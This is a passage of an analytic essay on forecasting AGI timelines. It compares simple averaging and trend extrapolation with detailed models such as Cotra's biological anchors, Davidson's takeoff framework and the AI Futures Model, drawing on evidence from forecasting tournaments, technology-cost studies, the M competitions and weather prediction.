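The largest test of pooled judgement on world events was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams put probabilities on questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to receive training in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams. After the first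 year, the project put the top 2%, the original superforecasters, into elite teams. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training, teamwork and the elite teams all improved accuracy.

The project did not simply average its forecasts. It gave more weight to people with better records and to more recent forecasts, then pushed the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. A standard formula for this is

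adjusted probability = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

where p is the pooled probability and a is greater than 1. If a is 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

Adjusting the average can make sense because averaging people's conclusions is different from combining their evidence. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces would multiply the 7 to 3 odds together three times and get 343 to 27, or 93%. If all three had instead read the same piece of evidence, 70% would be correct and any adjustment would make the average overconfident. The right value of a therefore depends on how much evidence people share, which the forecaster has to learn from past questions. A wrong adjustment can make the forecast worse. Moving from 70% to 84% improves the Brier score only if such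 events happen more than about 77% of the time.

According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), the project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. We can't credit all of this to the pooling method, since the project also trained and selected its forecasters. But it does show that it's possible to do better than a plain average of an ordinary crowd. Unlike AGI forecasters, the project could learn weights and adjustments from hundreds of questions with known answers, most of which resolved within months.

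Numerical forecasts raise the same problem of unshared evidence. Wallis explains an argument by Granger in which each forecaster has both public and private information. Suppose the public information points to 2040, and four forecasters each have independent private evidence that should make the date two years earlier. They all answer 2038, so that is the average. But the four pieces of evidence together should make the date eight years earlier, 2032. Averaging gives the public information full weight but each piece of private evidence only a quarter of its proper weight.

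An outsider usually sees only the final forecasts and can't tell which evidence the forecasters share. A study that Wallis describes worked around this problem by using revisions to the average forecast of economic growth in 38 countries. Its method could have reduced the typical error by about 5% in 2007 and 2008. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) also finds that a simple correction to the average often improves accuracy noticeably, and that a correction makes estimated optimal weights competitive again. These corrections need a series of earlier outcomes or revisions, so they suit quarterly economic data better than forecasts of a single distant date.

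### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested averaging on models instead of people. From April 2020, research groups sent it weekly forecasts of state and national deaths. Each forecast was a set of quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the number that deaths have a 90% chance of staying at or below, according to the model. The Hub's organisers combined the models with equal weights. At first they took the mean of each quantile, but in the summer of 2020 they switched to the median to limit the effect of outlying models.

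In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared the Hub's combined forecast with 27 individual models on deaths up to October 2021. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. The accuracy of individual models varied widely between places and periods, and only two-thirds of them beat a simple baseline that centred its forecast on the latest weekly figure. Stock and Watson had found something close to this with economic predictors, though here the components included detailed models of how the disease spreads. Averaging the models let the Hub benefit from that detail without knowing in advance which model was right.

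The organisers also tried weights based on past accuracy. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice when models' relative performance kept changing. Weights helped when some models had consistently done well.

Averaging does not correct errors that most models share, and most models missed rapid changes in COVID-19 case numbers. Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that combined forecasts again did better than other approaches, but that forecasts were least reliable when cases were changing quickly. As cases rose in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half.

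### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

There are several ways to average forecasters' probability distributions. Suppose one forecaster's distribution is centred on 2030 and another's on 2050, and both are bell curves with a standard deviation of five years. The average of their medians is 2040. If we average all the other quantiles in the same way, as the Hub did at first, we get a bell curve centred on 2040 that is as narrow as the originals.

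Alternatively, we can average the probabilities that the forecasters give to each year, which statisticians call a linear pool. Its median is also 2040, but it has humps around 2030 and 2050. Wallis gives its variance as the average of the individual variances plus a term for disagreement. Here the variance is 25 + 100, so the standard deviation is about 11 years instead of five.

The difference matters for planning. The linear pool gives a 42% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035, while the averaged quantiles give 16%. Both forecasters think there is a 16% chance that it will arrive between 2035 and 2045. The linear pool also gives 16% for that period, but the averaged quantiles give 68%.

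A third method, the logarithmic pool, multiplies the two probability densities, takes the square root and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. In this example it gives the same narrow curve as averaging the quantiles, but the two methods differ when one forecaster is more confident than the other. Suppose the first forecaster still says 2030 but with a standard deviation of four years, while the second says 2050 with a standard deviation of twelve. Averaging the quantiles still gives a median of 2040. The linear pool gives 2035, and the logarithmic pool gives 2032 because the confident forecaster has nine times as much influence on its centre. The choice of method can therefore move the median by eight years even when both forecasters have equal weights. An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same answer whether we update on new evidence before or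 after pooling. But it gives confident forecasters more influence whether or not their confidence is justified, and if one forecaster gives a year zero probability, the pool does too.

Whether to use a linear pool or average the quantiles depends on why forecasters disagree. If they hold different theories and one of them is probably right, the linear pool is sensible because it keeps each possibility open. If they are making noisy estimates of the same thing, the truth is more likely to lie in between, so averaging the quantiles is more reasonable. When AGI forecasters disagree by decades, it is often because they hold different theories, for example about whether AI will speed up its own development.

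Averaging medians is also a problem if some people doubt that AGI will ever arrive. Someone who gives it a 40% chance of ever happening has no median year. Leaving her out makes the average too early, whereas a linear pool can include her 60% chance of "never". The median of everyone's medians can include her too, by placing her after all the dated answers. Using the median also limits the influence of extreme views. If three people answer 2030, 2035 and 2100, the mean is 2055 but the median is 2035, and it would still be 2035 if the last person had said 2500.

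## The case for detailed AI timeline models

Most of the evidence for simple methods and equal weights comes from quantities such as sales, economic growth and weekly deaths, which people have measured many times and will soon measure again. AI timeline modellers think their problem is different. Nobody has observed an AGI, so no past data includes one. Spending on chips can't keep multiplying for decades, and AI may start to do the research that improves AI. Anyone who extrapolates a trend to a date for AGI makes assumptions about these matters, even if only that nothing will change. The modellers prefer to state their assumptions as numbers that other people can dispute.

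Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project make a fairly modest case for detailed models. Their best guess is that extending measured trends has a better record than intuition alone. But they think too many factors affect the date for anyone to weigh them all mentally, and that equations help them see what their beliefs imply.

### Biological Anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks when a developer will be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model". She treats computing power as the main obstacle, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives some reasons for doing so. The computation used in training had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while one measure of algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. Many successful algorithms were also decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing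 power to run them.

Cotra begins by estimating how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. She puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In case artificial networks are less efficient than brains, she allows the model ten times as many, 10¹⁶ for each "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second. A neural network of the usual kind running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Her formula is

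training operations = F × H × KPᵅ,

where F is the number of operations per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and KPᵅ is the number of data points the network has to learn from. With her central value for α, about 0.8, a network with twice as many parameters needs 1.7 times as many data points. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, that comes to about 10¹³.

H is the "effective horizon length", the number of subjective seconds needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. It is not the same as METR's time horizon. H might be one second for predicting the next word, but it could be a year or more for learning to master new skills over months. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. If H is nine hours (about 32,000 seconds), multiplying the central values gives about 3 × 10³³ operations. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead, and her median for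 that case is ten times higher.

Cotra also considers three cruder comparisons. The first takes the computation a brain does in 32 years, about 10²⁴ operations, and multiplies it by 1,000, partly because AI systems need much more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. The second adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations. The third assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

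| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon around 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon around nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon around a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is higher than 10²⁷ because Cotra ruled out training requirements below about 10²³ operations and reduced the probability of those from there up to 10²⁷. She did this because AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10²³ operations to train and had no transformative effect.

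She chose the weights by judgement. She thought there was a 90% chance that the amount of compute in the evolution anchor would be enough, and an 80% chance that the amount for the one-year horizon would be. She then divided the 80% among the anchors according to how plausible each seemed. The genome anchor, for instance, seemed less plausible because it implied that an AI able to pick up new video games as well as a person should cost only about $2 million to train, yet nobody had built one. Finally, she used the weights to average the hypotheses' distributions, as a linear pool averages the distributions of different forecasters.

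The other half of the model forecasts how much computation developers will be able to buy. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount required every two to three years. She estimated that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

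Round numbers close to Cotra's give a rough date. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, so $1 billion would have bought a thousand times as much computing in 2020, or about 10²⁶ operations. By 2025, cheaper computing and better algorithms would each have added two doublings, making $1 billion worth 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. After that, supply grows by 1.3 doublings a year, with 0.5 from higher spending and 0.4 each from cheaper computing and better algorithms. The nine-hour requirement is about 24 doublings away, so supply meets it in about 2044. The 30-second horizon gives 2035 and the one-year horizon gives 2053. Cotra also assumes growth eventually levels off, which delays the dates for anchors that require more computation.

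The chance that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is the share of the combined distribution below that year's supply. Epoch AI puts this chance at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thought the early figures were probably too high, because developers might hit other obstacles, and the late ones probably too low, because researchers would have had time to find other routes.

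Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation where Cotra worked, called this the best available method for estimating the date. But in *Forecasting transformative AI*, he also wrote that its complexity and many uncertain assumptions made it less reliable. He trusted it less than models of the spread of COVID-19, which were simpler, or climate models, which experts had worked on for decades.

### Adding research and the economy

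In Cotra's model, chips and algorithms improve at the same rate however much anyone spends on research. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, makes the rate depend on research effort, using a type of model from growth economics in which new ideas get harder to find. In a standard version,

growth rate of S is proportional to R / Sᵝ,

where S is the efficiency of algorithms, R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort doubles too.

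Davidson also counts the work that AI can do before AGI arrives. He estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and he interpolates the share of tasks that AI can do between those two levels. AI that does research tasks adds to R. This speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, which lets AI do more research tasks. He guesses that by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. In his simulations, AI gets from 20% to 100% about two and a half times as fast with this feedback as it would without it.

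The evidence for the 10,000-fold gap is weak. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, which suggests the gap could be as small as tenfold. But Davidson expected language models to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training computation than others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes almost six years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, but only two if it grows a hundredfold a year, which Davidson thinks possible. According to Astral Codex Ten, his changes moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043.

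Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the wider economy. One part of the model turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third calculates how automation affects output, consumption and further investment. Cotra had to forecast spending on AI separately, whereas GATE calculates it by assuming that the economy invests to maximize discounted consumption over time. With the model's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. Real investors may be more cautious or more enthusiastic than this convenient assumption about investment implies.

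### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 focuses on research at a leading AI company. Its main inputs are forecasts of the company's computing power and human workforce. The model divides the computing power in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders.

In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for neglecting another, so the tasks left to humans limit the project's speed. If AI did half of the coding tasks instantly, the human coders could all move to the other half, and at the model's default setting the company's coding labour would be worth 2.8 times as much. The model takes the square root of this, because doubling the number of coders doesn't double a project's speed, and gets a speed-up of about 1.7. If AI did 90% of the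 tasks instantly, the speed-up would be about 5.6.

Faster coding speeds up research by less than this, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments. The model combines coding and computing power into a rate of experimentation, then multiplies that rate by research taste to get the research effort R in the formula above. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and someone at the top one in a thousand has 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste.

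To predict when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, Lifland and colleagues must estimate how much effective compute it needs. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the original model set this level using METR's time horizons. The modellers converted the trend in time horizons from calendar time to effective compute, guessed how long a horizon an AC needs, and extended the trend that far. They then fitted the S-shaped curve so that it reaches 100% at that point and matches their estimate of today's coding uplift. The AC forecast is the date when the simulation reaches that level of effective compute. The SAR date depends in the same way on AI's simulated research taste.

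The same equations describe what happens once coding is fully automated. Suppose computing power then stops growing, so that only better taste can increase research effort. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of S, then R is proportional to Sᵐ, and the growth rate of S is proportional to Sᵐ / Sᵝ. Progress speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. The modellers don't know m or β, so they run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. With Lifland's ranges, progress speeds up in 38% of the runs.

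### Which level counts as AGI?

A trend line shows how fast a measurement is rising but not how high it has to go. Cotra's comparison with the brain gives a target that doesn't come from AI benchmarks. Critics can reply that she has six targets, the highest of which is ten trillion times the lowest.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because supply grows exponentially. At 1.3 doublings a year, a tenfold higher requirement delays the date by only about two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten also points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the estimates would barely change if the model kept only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. But if so, most of the anchors barely affect the median, and the model without them is close to a trend line with a threshold.

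Even a simple forecast can need a threshold. Lifland and Kokotajlo extrapolate the revenue of leading AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. Revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. They give this forecast some weight, but note that every earlier fast-growing technology industry has levelled off and that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI. Their own model has a similar problem, because it is unclear what time horizon an AC needs. The need for a threshold is therefore a good reason to research one extra number, but not to add dozens of others.

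*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the wide spread of anchors differently. Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard, but values the method for setting limits on the date. Those limits are wide, though, since Cotra left a 22% chance that the date would be after 2100 or that there would never be one.

### Inputs that may slow down

Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever. On Cotra's numbers, it would reach its cap in the early 2040s and then grow at about 3% a year. Effective compute would then double about every 14 months instead of every 9. A trend line fitted to dates would miss this slowdown. Lifland and colleagues think limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment could slow growth much sooner. When they lowered their projections for a leading company's computing power and workforce in 2025, the forecast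 date for their main coding milestone moved about a year later.

However, we can know that an input's growth must eventually slow without knowing when. A forecaster who expects the slowdown ten years too early may do worse than one who ignores it. Forecasters also disagree about the inputs themselves. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's estimates with those of superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters gave substantially different figures for hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and using their figures in Cotra's model substantially changed its results.

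Allowing for a slowdown doesn't require a large model either. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ties time horizons to computing power, so a forecaster who takes this approach has to predict only computing power. Chip orders and construction plans provide evidence about that a few years ahead. Splitting up a forecast is most useful when the inputs are easier to predict than AI's abilities, which is more likely for data centres due to open in two years than for spending in 2045.

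### Automation that bends the trend

Straight-line extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, and the error could be large. In Davidson's simulations, a gap that would take five years to close without this feedback takes two with it.

The size of the feedback is largely a guess, though, and plausible equations for it can be badly wrong. In their timelines model for *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario, Lifland and colleagues in effect assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. They hadn't noticed that this ignored diminishing returns. Correcting the mistake, and lowering their estimate of how much early AI systems would help, moved their forecast for a superhuman coder about two years later. They say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

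The effect of AI speeding up AI research is probably too small to be worth estimating for next year's benchmark scores, since the recent trend already includes any help that AI gives researchers now. But the effect could be very large by the time AI does most of the research. The case for modelling it is therefore strongest for forecasts of distant milestones, which nobody can check yet.

### Questions about what would happen if

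Governments may want to know how much a limit on computing power would delay AGI. If a treaty froze the size of training runs, then in a model like Cotra's, the 0.9 doublings a year from larger runs would stop while the 0.4 from better algorithms continued, so the remaining progress to AGI would take just over three times as long. The AI Futures Model would predict a longer delay if the treaty also limited computing power for experiments and AI coders, because algorithms would then improve more slowly.

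Davidson uses his model in a similar way. Holding the difficulty of AGI fixed, he finds that cutting two years from the transition between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100% delays AGI by about three years, because AI starts to help with research later. He also finds that if AGI needs only 10³¹ operations instead of his median of 10³⁶, the chance that the transition takes less than three years rises from about 50% to 70%.

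These answers depend on the equations, and data on ordinary progress may not show which equations are right. While computing power and algorithms both improve steadily, a model in which algorithmic progress depends on experiments can fit past data as well as one in which algorithms improve on their own, but the two would predict different effects from the treaty. A detailed model can help a government see which facts its decision depends on, such as how much computing power researchers need for experiments, but its estimate of the delay is much less certain than it looks.

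### Letting critics find the faulty part

Critics could examine Cotra's model piece by piece. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, by an early reader, disputed her estimates for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, on which she said she had spent relatively little time. Algorithmic progress later turned out to be the error that hurt her forecast most. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website, built by Epoch AI, where anyone can change the inputs to Davidson's model and see the effect.

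Publishing a model doesn't make it easy to check. Cotra's report has over 200 pages, and Epoch AI thought it likely that few people had read all of it. Critics also attacked its choice of anchors, and it took several years of data to show that this mattered much less than another complaint. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that complex models can be more accurate, but can also be harder to understand, more sensitive to their assumptions and more likely to overfit. Someone choosing many parameters can also adjust them until the date looks right. Lifland has said that he tried not to do this with the *AI 2027* model but probably did to some extent.

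He made that admission while defending the model against a detailed critique by the blogger titotal, who had found several mistakes in it. Lifland argued that the "least bad" model available was still worth publishing because it showed readers where the dates in *AI 2027* came from and gave others something to criticise and build on. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 and invited others to produce a better model. They have continued to revise their forecasts in public. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

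These are good reasons to publish a model, but not to believe the date it gives. Even the least bad detailed model could be less accurate than a trend line, and readers may mistake guessed inputs for measured ones. Lifland agreed that the *AI 2027* forecast should perhaps have carried a warning about this, though he worried that a warning would make people dismiss the forecast altogether. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own forecast was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. By the end of 2025, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

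## When have detailed models beaten simple ones in other fields?

Detailed models of the atmosphere forecast the weather far better than any simple rule, but detailed models of the energy system badly misjudged the cost of solar power. The falling cost of technologies like solar power is probably the closest precedent for AI, partly because AI depends on computer hardware, which has also become cheaper.

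### Technology costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on cost records for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast costs in later years and measured the errors, then repeated this from other starting years.

Two of the simplest formulas did well. Moore's law, in its general form, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

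cost = B × exp(−mt),

where t is time and m is the rate of decline. Wright's law assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production x, the total ever made, doubles:

cost = B / xʷ.

Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law came close. The reason is that production usually grew exponentially too. If x = A × exp(gt), substituting it into Wright's law gives

cost = (B / Aʷ) × exp(−wgt),

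which is Moore's law with m equal to wg. Knowing how production affects cost therefore adds little while production itself follows a steady trend. The test also gave Wright's law an advantage, because it used the production that actually occurred, which a real forecaster would have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a follow-up study from 2017, again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped much.

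Adding variables made forecasts worse. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison. Another formula, which combined cumulative and annual production, was less accurate than simpler ones at long range, which they blamed on its extra parameter. However, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas.

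Forecasts also got worse with distance, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast this should happen. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and that later shocks do not undo earlier ones. Their forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average yearly change over the last m years. (This m is a number of years, not the rate in Moore's law.) The expected squared error τ years ahead is

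K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, since an error in the yearly rate is repeated every year.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. For fast-improving ones, K was roughly three-quarters of a normal year's progress. We can use that ratio to convert the formula into an error in dates, which is how many years early or late a technology would reach a given cost.

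| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 16 years of data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 7.5 years | 5.0 years |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. Errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another. Doubling the squared error raises the bottom row of the table to about 11 and 7 years. If AI behaves like these technologies, a trend fitted to a few years of data could easily misdate a milestone 20 years away by a decade, even if everyone agrees on what measured level counts as reaching it.

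These results may overstate how well extrapolating trends works. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their full records, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. AI is certainly improving now, but the study doesn't show how often trends like this stop.

### How energy models misjudged solar power

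Large energy-economy models calculate the cheapest way to supply the world's energy under a given climate policy, and governments use them for planning. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 of these models' projections for the cost of solar power systems, made by nine modelling teams and covering 2010 to 2020. On average, they projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall of as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that was a fall of about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate. Averaging the projections didn't help, because they all underestimated how fast costs would fall.

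Many of these models include Wright's law, so their basic account of how costs fall was reasonable. But they also calculate the cheapest path assuming perfect knowledge of the future, and without limits, that path has solar panels being built implausibly fast to bring down their price. Modellers therefore capped how quickly a technology could spread and added "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. These constraints were guesses about when a trend would end, and they made the forecasts worse. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor costs, and solar prices repeatedly fell below them.

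Way and colleagues used Wright's law without the floors and gave a range of probable costs. In their tests on past data, most later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell inside the method's 95% ranges. This was easier than forecasting from scratch because they gave the method the amounts that people later built. A forecast from 2010 that used a plain version of Wright's law is a better test. It predicted solar costs in 2020 far more accurately than any of the energy models' projections from the time.

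The comparison is a little unfair to the energy modellers, who call their results projections, not forecasts. Their models also did better on established technologies such as fossil fuels. Simple trends would have been too pessimistic too, since the price of solar modules had fallen by only about 10% a year since 1980. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a test on six energy technologies in which expert forecasts and fitted trends both underestimated progress. The three main studies here are also not independent, because Doyne Farmer is an author of all three and they share much of their data. But these caveats are not enough to explain the gap between 2.6% and 15%.

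### Forecasting competitions since 2018

The first three Makridakis competitions mostly favoured simple methods. The later ones had far more data, and complex methods began to win.

The M4 forecasting competition had 49 entrants and 100,000 time series, ranging from hourly to yearly (INSEAD Knowledge, *Decision Makers Should Rely on Hybrid Forecasting Models*). Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a method that was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, an average of simple methods (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018, *The M4 Competition*). He combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. The smoothing formulas adapted to each series separately, while the network learned patterns that many series shared.

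Combinations of methods took 12 of the top 17 places. The runner-up averaged eight methods with weights chosen by a machine-learning algorithm. Estimated weights often do no better than equal ones when the track record is short, but this algorithm had a very large number of series to learn from. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat the benchmark, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) later got simple machine-learning methods close to the winner's accuracy, but only on the hourly series.

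Complex models won more clearly in M5, where 5,507 teams forecast 42,840 series of daily sales at Walmart, 28 days ahead (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The best benchmark used exponential smoothing for each product in each store and added up the results. The winning team's error was 22.4% lower than the benchmark's. Nikolopoulos (2022) calls this a first for pure machine learning.

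Most teams gained nothing from complexity, though. Only 7.5% beat the best benchmark, and more than half did worse than a forecast that repeated the last value. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten the benchmark, but chose a worse one as their final entry. The winner, an undergraduate, had tested his models on four earlier 28-day periods. He built 220 models, but he forecast each series with an equally weighted average of only six. The teams in second and third place also used equal weights. Makridakis and colleagues add that the median of four ordinary statistical methods had been about as accurate as the two best entries in M4.

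The leading M5 teams had two advantages over the benchmark. They trained their models on data from thousands of related products at once, and they used information about prices, promotions and special events. Adding promotions and events made exponential smoothing 6% more accurate and a Box–Jenkins model 13% more accurate. Retailers plan their promotions in advance, so this information had almost no forecasting error.

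The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales but by only 3% for individual products, whose sales were more erratic. Part of that difference may come from the benchmark, which added up thousands of separate forecasts to get the total instead of forecasting it directly.

Complex models gained almost nothing in M6. In *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) asked teams to forecast the returns of 50 stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds over 12 successive four-week periods. For each asset, teams gave the probability that it would finish in each fifth of the 100, ranked by return. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth. Teams also chose investments, and the benchmark for these was an equal investment in every asset.

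Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 23.3% beat the forecasting benchmark, 28.8% beat the investment benchmark and 6.7% beat both. If success at forecasting were unrelated to success at investing, we would expect the same 6.7% to beat both (23.3% of 28.8%). The teams that beat both improved on the forecasting benchmark by at most 2.2%. A winning margin can also exaggerate skill. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) shows that a team with no ability to pick investments can improve its chance of coming first by choosing its bets according to its current rank.

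M6 had plenty of data and skilled entrants, but traders quickly exploit any pattern that helps predict prices, which removes the pattern. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway beat the American stock market for 38 years up to 2002 but not over the following 20. Makridakis and colleagues think a major reason was that other investors had learned his methods.

### Why detailed weather models win

Meteorologists compare their forecasts with those from two simple rules. Persistence predicts that the weather will stay as it is, and climatology predicts the average for the time of year. If a storm is a thousand kilometres away and heading towards a city, persistence forecasts don't reflect it until it arrives, and climatology forecasts never do.

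A physics-based weather model can forecast a storm's arrival. It starts with estimates of the pressure, temperature, wind and humidity at points on a three-dimensional grid. It uses the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate what these will be a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The laws are well understood and don't change, so the model can work for a storm unlike any in the local records.

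Weather forecasting needed consistent measurements as well as good equations. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a forecast, calculated by hand, in which the air pressure in part of Europe rose by 145 hectopascals in six hours. That is more than the difference between a severe storm and the finest weather, but the actual pressure barely changed. His equations were mostly sound, but small inconsistencies in his starting measurements produced huge false movements of air in the calculation. Forecasters now have satellites and fast computers, and correct their models with new measurements several times a day. Even so, small errors grow until, after about two weeks, a detailed forecast of the day's weather is hardly better than the average for that time of year.

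Learned weather models now rival or beat the physics-based ones. They learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, rather than solving the physical equations. According to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), they appeared around 2022 and matured in the 2025 hurricane season. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's model can give an extra day of warning.

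Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that by early September DeepMind's model had forecast the paths of that year's storms better than every other publicly available model and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The Atlantic part of this record came from weaker storms, because the Atlantic's first hurricane of the year did not form until October. The model did well on that hurricane too. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly forecast the western Florida Panhandle.

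Learned weather models are complex too, so their success is not a victory for simplicity. They have a vast number of parameters, which developers can estimate only because the past provides so many examples. The training data also depend on physics, since meteorologists use physics-based models to fill the gaps between old measurements. Forecasters can therefore predict the atmosphere in detail either from known laws or from a huge number of past cases, but AGI forecasters have neither.

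### The conditions under which detail pays

A short calculation shows what these cases have in common. Suppose that a forecaster predicts an outcome from one input, such as AI capability from computing power. Her forecast can go wrong because she misjudges the input, because her equation is inaccurate, or because the equation leaves something out. If these errors are independent, she will do better than a trend fit when

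b²V + E + R < T.

Here V is the expected squared error of her forecast of the input, and b is how strongly the outcome responds to the input. E is the error from estimating or guessing the equation, R is the error from whatever the equation omits, and T is the expected squared error of the trend fit. When T is 9 and E + R is 5, for example, she gains only if b²V is below 4. Each further input she has to forecast adds another term to the left side.

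**Many scored cases.** A forecaster with many past outcomes can estimate an equation accurately, which makes E small. She can also find out if her favourite model is worse than a simple one, though hundreds of M5 teams failed to do so. There are no past outcomes for the arrival of AGI. AI benchmarks provide over a thousand scores, but the scores cover only a few years of progress. Testing another fifty models this year would show more precisely how capable AI is today, but it would help much less in predicting how fast AI will improve in the 2030s.

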